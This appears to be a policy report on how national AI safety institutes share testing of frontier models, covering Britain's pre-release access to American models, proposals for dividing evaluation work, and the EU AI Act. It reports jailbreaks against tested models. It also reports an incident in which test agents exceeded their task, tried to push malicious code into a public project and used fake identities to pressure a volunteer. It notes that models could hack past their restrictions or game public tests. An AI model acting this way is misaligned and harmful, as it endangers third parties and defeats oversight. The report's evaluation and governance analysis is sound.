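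Other accounts are less clear about the American role. The Network's February 2025 summary credits the United States with input and analysis on the hacking tests. In *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, Japan AISI counts ten participating countries, but it may have been counting the Network's members. The teams in the third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, but that code is public, so its use does not show that American staff took part.

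The United States stayed in the Network. It sent representatives to Vancouver in July 2025, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December. In February 2026 CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the points of consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and said they reflected many of CAISI's efforts. It added that CAISI would use the Network to promote innovation, counter authoritarian influence and "advocate for U.S. interests". The July 2026 guidance builds heavily on a NIST draft about automated tests.

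The United States most likely stopped running joint tests after the pilot but kept a strong influence over the methods. Participation in each exercise also seems to have been optional from the start, since only three of the ten members ran the pilot. "Withdrew" is therefore too strong, but Rost has a point that the United States, home to many leading developers, did little of the later testing.

### Which institute tests which model

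The joint tests give good reason to think that national institutes can share methods. The institutes traced a false disagreement to its cause, used a common set-up across several countries and caught errors that one institute alone would probably have missed. But anyone could download the models they named, and most of the test questions were public. To evaluate whether an unreleased model could help with biological weapons, the institutes would have to trust each other with trade secrets and dangerous information, and the joint exercises did not test whether they would.

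The Network has also not assigned models or types of risk to particular members, although researchers have proposed ways to divide the testing. Each institute chooses its own work, subject to its national law and what developers allow. The Network has not set capability thresholds, and its members have not agreed to recognize each other's results. If the British and Singaporean institutes reached opposite verdicts on a new model, each government would have to decide for itself which to believe.

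## Britain's access to unreleased American models

Britain has early access, which the joint tests lacked, to frontier models that only their developers can run. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models before release, but nearly all of them belong to American companies, and no law requires those companies to share them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of the companies to withhold new models from the institute, and in October it reportedly reversed its position.

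### An institute that relies on consent

AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the British science department. Its job is to study what advanced AI can do and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control remained a concern.

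In June 2023 the science department had one AI researcher. About a year later AISI had over 30 technical researchers and an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, the government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025 and its yearly budget is about £66 million, so the larger sum probably covers several years. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

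By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government does not usually say which ones. When a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access that Google gave for Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell when a developer stops sharing its models.

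Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute a legal power to demand models. Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. When asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them.

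Britain's lack of power over launches matters even when its access to models is good. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. The member said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and said that the government had advised British companies on their defences. She did not respond directly to the claim about the release and declined to promise a power to delay or prevent launches.

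By August the government sounded a little more open to regulation. Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, told the journalist Paul Sandle that he would consider it if it came to seem a better option. Britain's position is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in places without their own frontier developer had the power to act on their findings.

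### The 2024 agreement with the United States

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test AI together. GZERO Media called this the world's first bilateral agreement on AI safety. Their AI safety institutes were to build a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*.

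By the end of the year, the institutes had also tested two unreleased models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined both models' knowledge of biology and ability to hack, write software and develop AI. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the results with those of earlier models.

The British and American institutes attacked the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that known kinds of jailbreak routinely got past the versions they tested. The o1 model performed about as well as the comparison models in most areas. The main exception was hacking, where the American institute found that o1 solved some cryptography challenges that none of the others had. These were early tests done in limited time.

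In 2024, the American and British governments examined the same unreleased American models side by side. By 2026, the American government wanted more control over who saw a model and when.

### From an order to a request

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One speaker in the Lords debate said the company had been given less than 90 minutes to do so. Another understood that the order was a response to security flaws and that American companies had lost access to the models too. The British government spent a weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The institute was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July, so either the block had ended by then or it had never covered the institute.

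Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government also began deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes. The White House called this voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

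Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to organisations in the United States. It was the first Anthropic model the British institute had been unable to test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

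On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

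### What exactly did Washington ask?

Journalists described the request in at least three ways, and the differences matter for Britain.

- The companies should wait until the US government had tested a model. Politico's account ran this way, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Britain would then come second, but might still see the model before its release.
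- The companies needed approval. A Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit says that US authorities first had to consider the models secure. If they never did, Britain might never see them.
- The companies should not share models with the institute before release at all. This version is in a Reuters story carried by CNA, which relays the Telegraph newspaper. It would have ended British pre-deployment testing of these companies' models.

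The first version fits the known facts best. The American official said the policy covered every new frontier model, yet the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both can be true if American testers went first. But nobody has published the request, and the policy may have become stricter between August and September.

It is also unclear whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was and calls the request a ban. But the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation. Anthropic did say at launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. That makes American influence likely but does not show that the company was following this particular request.

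### The reversal and afterwards

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

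Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reports of the September request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan's announcement is good evidence that testing was going on, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had resumed sharing its models.

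Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the interruption may have been longer. It seems to have begun by 1 September for Anthropic's models. Some work on American models continued throughout, and AISI published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

The clearest sign of cooperation since then came on 1 December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).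 The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the testers had intended. Despite these limitations, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The institute turned off the models' safeguards for these tests, which ordinary customers cannot do, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. It is unclear from the news accounts whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Whether it tests Anthropic's models would help show how complete the reversal was.

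### Why asking was enough

The institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and an American developer depends on its own government far more than on Britain's. The June order had already shown both companies that the US government could turn a request into an order within hours. A company could comply with the September request without breaking British law. The US government could therefore stop a British evaluation just by asking, without publishing the request or giving Britain a chance to object.

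Britain had little to bargain with. Its lobbying failed in June and apparently succeeded in October, and the US government made the decision both times.

A British statute would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so the company would have lost nothing by refusing. If American law forbade the export, an American developer would have to disobey one of the two governments, probably Britain's. But a statute could force Washington to issue a formal order where a private request had been enough. An order is more visible, and a company can challenge it in court.

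There is also a case for leaving the arrangement voluntary, because developers might offer less access if a law set a minimum. They have let the institute switch off filters and study models in configurations that they do not sell. De Zoete told the parliamentary committee that trusted relationships let the institute test models representing the industry's main jumps in capability. This is a fair defence of the system in normal times, but trust between the institute and a company does not help when the company's home government tells it to stop providing access.

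The American wish to review new models first was also understandable. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, its home country has good reason to fix its own systems before copies of the model or test results go abroad. But an American review protects a British hospital only if the US government shares what it learns or makes the developer fix the problem.

Without early access, Britain could still test models after their public release, and it needs no permission to test those with downloadable weights. The institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of that length could be serious for a government trying to warn its network operators before attackers have the same tools.

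Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do more work that does not depend on privileged access, such as research on verification (checking that a state or company has done what it promised) and support for British testing firms. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another request, but it would not show Britain what an unreleased model can do.

### Who answers for harm caused by a test?

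A state that evaluates a foreign model can also endanger others. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Staff had set AI agents to work on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

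In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent had broken out of a sealed test environment.

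Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur. The task was also very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it could not succeed legitimately. The institute could not establish when or to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

If someone had been harmed, Britain could not have blamed a private company, as a developer's home state can, because AISI is part of the British government and a state is responsible for what its own bodies do. The danger also began on British systems, so Britain would have had the primary duty to prevent harm abroad, even though American companies had built the models.

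It is less clear whether Britain would have breached that duty. An injured party could point to the institute's own admissions that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Britain could reply that other evaluators commonly used the same settings and that its staff contained the problem fast. That reply would be much weaker if the same thing happened again.

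Anthropic and OpenAI might share the blame, since their models took actions nobody had requested. But they had supplied those models to a trusted tester that wanted the filters off. How a court would divide the loss would depend on national law and the companies' terms of access. The institute's account covers causes and remedies but not liability.

There is also no settled procedure for reporting and investigating such events. The institute investigated itself, told the affected parties it could identify, and began arranging an outside review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a September letter about a similar incident at OpenAI, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to AI incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another committee complained that it had waited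 almost two months for the institute to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). In October an American task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but a foreign institute is not a developer.

The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Other governments that want to test unreleased models would need similar precautions. Each additional laboratory running a model without its filters is another place where an accident could start, which is a reason to avoid needlessly repeating the most dangerous tests. But the risk of accidents is not a strong reason to leave all those tests to the home state or its companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that summer that their agents had broken into other organisations'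 systems during testing.

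## Proposals to divide the testing among national institutes

If ten national institutes each tested every new frontier model, they would repeat much of the same work ten times, including the most dangerous tests. Researchers have proposed ways for the institutes to share the work by agreement among themselves, without a new treaty. Small agreements of this kind already exist. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes one in which the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

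Governments could divide the testing in three basic ways. Each institute could specialise in one kind of risk, the institute in the developer's home state could test a model for everyone, or several institutes could test the same thing separately and compare results. They could also combine these approaches.

### Who should build the tests

Before a test can be run, someone has to work out how a model might help cause harm, turn this into tasks that a model can attempt, and decide how to grade the answers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to organise this work.

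- A national institute builds the test itself. It can use classified information, keep the test secret and stay independent of the developer. The work is expensive, though, and does nothing to develop testing skills outside government.
- An institute hires outside experts to work with it. It gains specialist knowledge and can still use secrets and watch the quality, but coordination takes time and money.
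- Outside groups build tests on their own, with grants from an institute or an AI company. They can try unusual ideas and repeat each other's work, but the government has less control over quality.
- The developer builds the test. This is cheap, and the developer has the experts and full access to the model, but it also gains from a test that makes its product look safe.

To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria but list only eight. Four concern the risk: the specialist knowledge needed, the need for secret information, the urgency, and whether the developer has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the testing method: how much access to the model it requires, its cost, the technical skills it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

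They apply the criteria in two steps. They first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, money, clearances or access to build the test. Among the rest, they ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough for a risk this serious. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a government could detect a bad test, and how long that would take.

The paper gives three examples of how to divide the testing. National institutes and related public bodies would build the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the builder needs deep access to the model and perhaps classified data. For an uplift study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, the paper proposes funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. It proposes the same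 for hacking tests that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

### The same criteria applied to governments

Thurnherr and colleagues mostly compare kinds of organisation within one country. They say little about how to divide testing between countries, except that institutes in countries with frontier developers might build and run the most critical tests for the other institutes. But most of their criteria can also be applied to states, and different criteria favour different states.

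| Criterion | States it favours |
|---|---|
| Secrecy and clearances | States with weapons experts in government and partners they already trust with secrets |
| Access to the model | The developer's home state |
| Skills | States with established institutes, or with speakers of the language under test |
| Cost | Rich states, or groups of states that share a laboratory |
| Urgency | Whichever state already has a suitable test |
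| Freedom from conflicts of interest | States without a frontier developer of their own |

Access and secrecy both favour the United States, though it does badly on conflicts of interest. In May 2026 its institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June.

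No state does well on every criterion, and the criteria have no fixed weights that would settle which state should run a test. Thurnherr and colleagues' approach to companies could also work for states: a tester with a conflict of interest can do the work if somebody else can verify it. The developer's home state could run the test, and a state without a frontier developer could check it. The second state would need enough access to repeat at least part of the work.

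Secrecy may exclude fewer states than it seems to. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because much biological testing concerns skills that are not secret, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. A country without a weapons programme could do that testing if it had biologists and access to the model.

Money is a bigger obstacle for small countries. CFG's 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, put the British institute's funding at £100 million, the EU AI Office's initial budget at €46.5 million and the American institute's at $10 million for the year. These figures are old and cover different periods, but they show how unequal funding was even among the early members. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where experts discussed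 regional institutes, which could let neighbouring countries share the cost.

### Which tests need a public body

Governments could also leave some of the testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how the United States audits nine risky industries or products, including civil aircraft, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, radio devices, company accounts and medical software. It divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and records who did each part.

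They then ranked the nine by how critical the audits were. An audit counted as more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the company's claims were expensive to verify, or the auditor would see sensitive information. Government bodies did more of the work where audits were critical and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, government bodies are heavily involved in all three parts. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

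Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks when the testers need to see inside the model or have more access than an ordinary customer. Under government supervision, private firms could do most of the simpler tests through the ordinary interface and audit a company's management and security. A public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this work.

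Stein and colleagues described what American regulators do but did not measure whether it works. Their study covered only nine cases and used rough measures, such as an analyst's salary to estimate how rare a skill is. It also looked at each regime within a single country, so "public body" could mean any government's. Still, few countries could afford hundreds of specialists, which is a good argument for sharing them. Because only a few companies build frontier models, a handful of public bodies might be enough for the most sensitive tests.

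### Specialisation by risk area

Under specialisation, one institute might test every model for biological risks and another for hacking. Each would build expertise, tools and a record of earlier models to compare with new ones. *Safer together*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, suggests a looser version in which some institutes concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluations, while all share what they learn.

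The most detailed proposal, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), covers only the British institute and the EU AI Office. At the time, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. The paper suggests that the British institute lead on new methods, the most advanced capabilities and free testing software. The AI Office would standardise evaluations, build them into regulation and support private testers. It could also use British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks when enforcing the EU's AI law.

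Under the proposal, specialisation makes sense if both sides benefit about equally. It works badly if one side's tools are useful only in its own country, or if its politics shape what it measures. The proposal also keeps evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model separate. These are often the most important tests for catastrophic risk, so the work that is easiest to divide tends to matter less.

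*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) similarly suggests that institutes share methods for testing national security risks only if their countries already share intelligence and can protect the material. Four of the Network's ten members, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The other six are France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, some of which have other intelligence ties. If an institute from one of the four specialised in biological weapons, it could therefore give the other six its conclusions but perhaps not its methods.

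There is demand for such a specialist. After the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners.

Countries that rely on a specialist may gradually lose the ability to judge its work. The Network's three joint testing exercises suggest how this could happen. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and the records do not show whether either country chose its role.

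The paper's remedy is for participants to specialise, with each leading on at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including how to measure and grade it. Each participant would get direct access to the model and computing power, and could keep using the tools afterwards. This would cost more than having one leader run everything, but more institutes could run tests themselves and question one another's results.

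Specialized institutes could also miss dangers that involve more than one specialty. A model's hacking skill matters for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks, because the model might use it to get around its restrictions. If the hacking institute studied only attacks that people order, and the loss-of-control institute assumed another institute had covered hacking, neither might test whether the model could hack past its restrictions.

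### A lead evaluator in the home state

The alternative is to divide the work by developer instead of by risk. Each state's institute would test the models of that state's companies for every danger, and other states would accept the results under mutual recognition. A developer would face one set of tests instead of ten, and fewer people would handle its unreleased model. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes mutual recognition agreements that would let a system certified in one region operate in another if it met shared minimum requirements.

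Governments already supervise international banks in roughly this way. A large bank has its headquarters in one country (the home country) and subsidiaries in others (the host countries). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes them.

1. The home supervisor watches the whole group, including its foreign business. Supervisors call this consolidated supervision, and Better Regulation's *Principle 12* (2024) gives the standard's text, under which the supervisor must monitor all aspects of the group's business and apply safety standards to them as appropriate.
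2. Each host supervisor looks after the subsidiary in its own country. A subsidiary is a legally separate company, so the host can set rules for it.
3. The two exchange information. According to BIS, this helps the home supervisor deal with risks in the host country, while its knowledge of the whole group can help the host. Trust in each other's assessments also saves scarce staff and reduces the burden on banks.
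4. Supervisors of the same bank can form a "supervisory college", which BIS defines as a set of continuing relationships that covers any contact among them, from meetings and calls to secure websites.
5. All supervisors work to common minimum standards. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets out 29 of them, and the first 13 concern the supervisors' own powers and duties. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the principles to assess national supervisors, as BIS's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* explains.
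6. Some banks may not operate at all. Supervisors must not license shell banks, which have no real presence in the country where they are registered, and host supervisors must not let them do business, according to BIS.

For AI, the home institute would test the underlying model, including versions that the developer uses only in-house. Market states would test what differs locally, such as safeguards in their own languages and local services that connect to the model. A college of institutes for each large developer would give market states a regular place to ask questions. Market states could refuse models from a country without a competent institute, much as host supervisors refuse shell banks. An outside review of each institute, like the reviews of bank supervisors, would resemble a separate proposal to certify whole states.

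The comparison with bank supervision is weakest on what the host country can control. A host supervisor can restrict a bank's local subsidiary, but a frontier model has no separate local part to restrict, because the same weights serve customers everywhere. Blocking sales also does not stop an attacker abroad from using the model against the country. A country where the model is sold therefore relies more on the home country's testing than a host bank supervisor relies on the home supervisor.

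Bank supervisors also have legal powers, whereas several AI institutes depend on developers' consent. Their system of cooperation took a long time to build. *Principle 13* (Better Regulation, 2024) lists a 1979 paper on consolidated supervision, 2006 guidance on sharing information and 2014 principles for supervisory colleges among the sources for the Basel principles on home and host supervisors. AI institutes could copy the finished design, but trust between supervisors takes time to develop, and the first institutes date only from 2023.

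A home supervisor may be too lenient in both banking and AI, because governments like to protect their large banks as well as their AI developers. In banking, supervisory colleges and outside reviews help to catch this. In AI, the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain, which suggests that a home government might cut off information just when a partner most wanted it.

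Mutual recognition also requires states to agree on what a result means. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations of the same model may reach different conclusions if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and attack tasks. In the twenty places that Schwab and colleagues studied, governments had started to require tests but had mostly not specified what passing would mean, so other states would often have no defined standard to accept.

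States could avoid part of this problem by accepting the home institute's measurements but judging the risk themselves. In a hypothetical case, the home institute might report that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks. Each market state would accept that score and apply its own capability threshold. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Britain and the EU, in which both would use a common method to measure risk but could set their own limits. Sharing measurements would save most of the laboratory work without requiring any state to accept another's risk tolerance, but each market state would need enough detail about the test to interpret the score.

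### What Britain and the United States would share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the two best-placed institutes, those of Britain and the United States, should tell the other members of the Network, and in how much detail. Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share, then considers whether it is a company secret or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

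If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should not give it to the whole Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and they should decide case by case.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research results | Results from unreleased models |
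| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Risk estimates and forecasts | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Model weights and other trade secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Evaluation results, once the model is on the market | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr argues that sharing is in Britain's and the United States' own interest. If other institutes adopt similar standards, American and British companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and developers would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other institutes could also contribute more to common research if they did not have to start from nothing. Sharing may also reassure countries that bear the risks of AI but have little control over it.

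The reasons to withhold information mostly concern leaks and companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer whose secrets spread might stop cooperating, which would hurt an institute that has no power to compel it. Test methods are also hard to separate from dangerous knowledge, because hackers could use a good method for drawing out a model's hidden hacking ability. Even from a test result alone, a rival could learn which line of research is worth pursuing.

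These are good reasons, but they make mutual recognition harder. A market state that relies on the home state's test needs the results before the model goes on sale, and Thurnherr would withhold them from the Network at that stage. After release, the results would be shared case by case, which would help the market state respond to harm but not prevent it. The delay would be especially harmful for a model whose weights anyone can download.

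The proposal also treats Britain and the United States as a pair with privileged access, though she notes that such advantages may not last. The reported American request of September 2026 put Britain closer to the position of the institutes it was supposed to inform.

Adan and colleagues propose secure channels for technical details, like those financial intelligence units use to share information about suspected crime. A home institute could also send a short warning before release that gives the type of danger, the level of ability and the institute's confidence in the result, but not the method. A market state could not verify the warning but could still alert its hospitals and network operators.

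### An invented example of duplicate testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten institutes each test six new frontier models for five risks. Each institute has to run 30 campaigns, one for each model and risk, which makes 300 in total. If a campaign takes three weeks and an institute can run one at a time, each institute needs 90 weeks, and the models will be out of date before it finishes.

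If each of the five risk areas had one lead institute and one checker, each of the ten institutes would have one role and run six campaigns, which would take 18 weeks. The institutes would run 60 campaigns in total. Assigning one specialist to each area, with no checker, would halve that to 30.

Dividing the testing saves resources, but the institutes will miss more dangers. Suppose that a single institute misses a real danger one time in five, and that the institutes' mistakes are independent.

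| Arrangement | Campaigns | Chance that every tester misses a danger |
|---|---|---|
| All ten institutes test everything | 300 | About 1 in 10 million |
| One lead and one checker per area | 60 | 1 in 25 |
| One specialist per area | 30 | 1 in 5 |

Adding the first checker reduces the risk from 20% to 4% and requires 30 extra campaigns. Adding the other eight institutes would require 240 more and could remove at most the remaining four percentage points. On these numbers, a lead and a checker strike a much better balance between risk and workload than either a lone specialist or universal testing.

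Institutes that use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the shared method can never detect one danger in ten, and that each institute independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each institute then misses one danger in five overall, because 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/5. The chance that two institutes both miss a danger is 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/81 = 1/9, nearly three times the 1/25 it would be if all their misses were independent. Ten institutes using the same method would still miss about one danger in ten. Adding one institute with a truly different method would therefore reduce missed dangers more than adding nine that use the lead institute's method.

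Tests by different institutes could realistically share weaknesses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the automated graders in the Network's exercise on agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Any institute that relied on the same graders would have inherited their errors. A model that recognised a public test could also fool two institutes that both used that test. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes share too much or avoid duplication completely.

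This is in tension with the Network's work on common methods, which makes results easier to compare. Institutes could agree on how to define a danger, keep records and report uncertainty, but let the checker write its own tasks and use its own graders. For a biological risk, the lead might run automated tests while the checker studied whether people did better at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help. The two results would be harder to compare, but less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

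The institutes would also need a rule for disagreements. If each institute misses 20% of real dangers and their mistakes are independent, both would notice a real danger 64% of the time, only one would notice it 32% of the time, and neither would notice it 4% of the time. If one warning is enough to trigger action, they miss only that 4%. If the lead's verdict always wins, the checker adds nothing and the miss rate is still 20%. If both must agree before anyone acts, they miss 36%, which is more than the lead would miss alone.

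Acting on a single warning would produce more false alarms, and a developer facing weeks of delay would object, perhaps with its home government's support. A sensible compromise would be for a single warning to trigger a short pause and a third test by another institute. But institutes without the legal power to impose a pause could only recommend one, so the governments involved would have to agree beforehand on who could order it.

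## The European Union and other states that use models built elsewhere

The European Union can order a company to keep a model off its market, which most national institutes cannot do. It has this power because frontier developers want European customers. The EU sets duties for anyone who offers a model in its market, wherever they trained it, and can fine those who breach these duties. Developers still do most of the testing.

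### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises these providers.

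Providers have more obligations under the AI Act if their model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). This number is easy to work out in advance but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate other models itself. According to the Commission's AI Act help page, developers must also notify it when they know they are building a model with systemic risk.

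Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming).
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattack and loss of control.
- Keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

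Publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to a 2026 report by the Arabic news site Arab48.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or set thresholds for the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies some of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

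According to Schwab and colleagues, the safety chapter adds a list of systemic risks, from major accidents to loss of control and help with weapons. It also adds uplift studies, which almost no other government document mentions, an obligation not to proceed in some loss-of-control cases, and staged deadlines for incident reports. The Code covers near misses too, but a developer has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety case for the model no longer holds. The developer therefore decides whether the AI Office learns about the near miss.

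The Code is voluntary. Developers may use it to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do. Only an official technical standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

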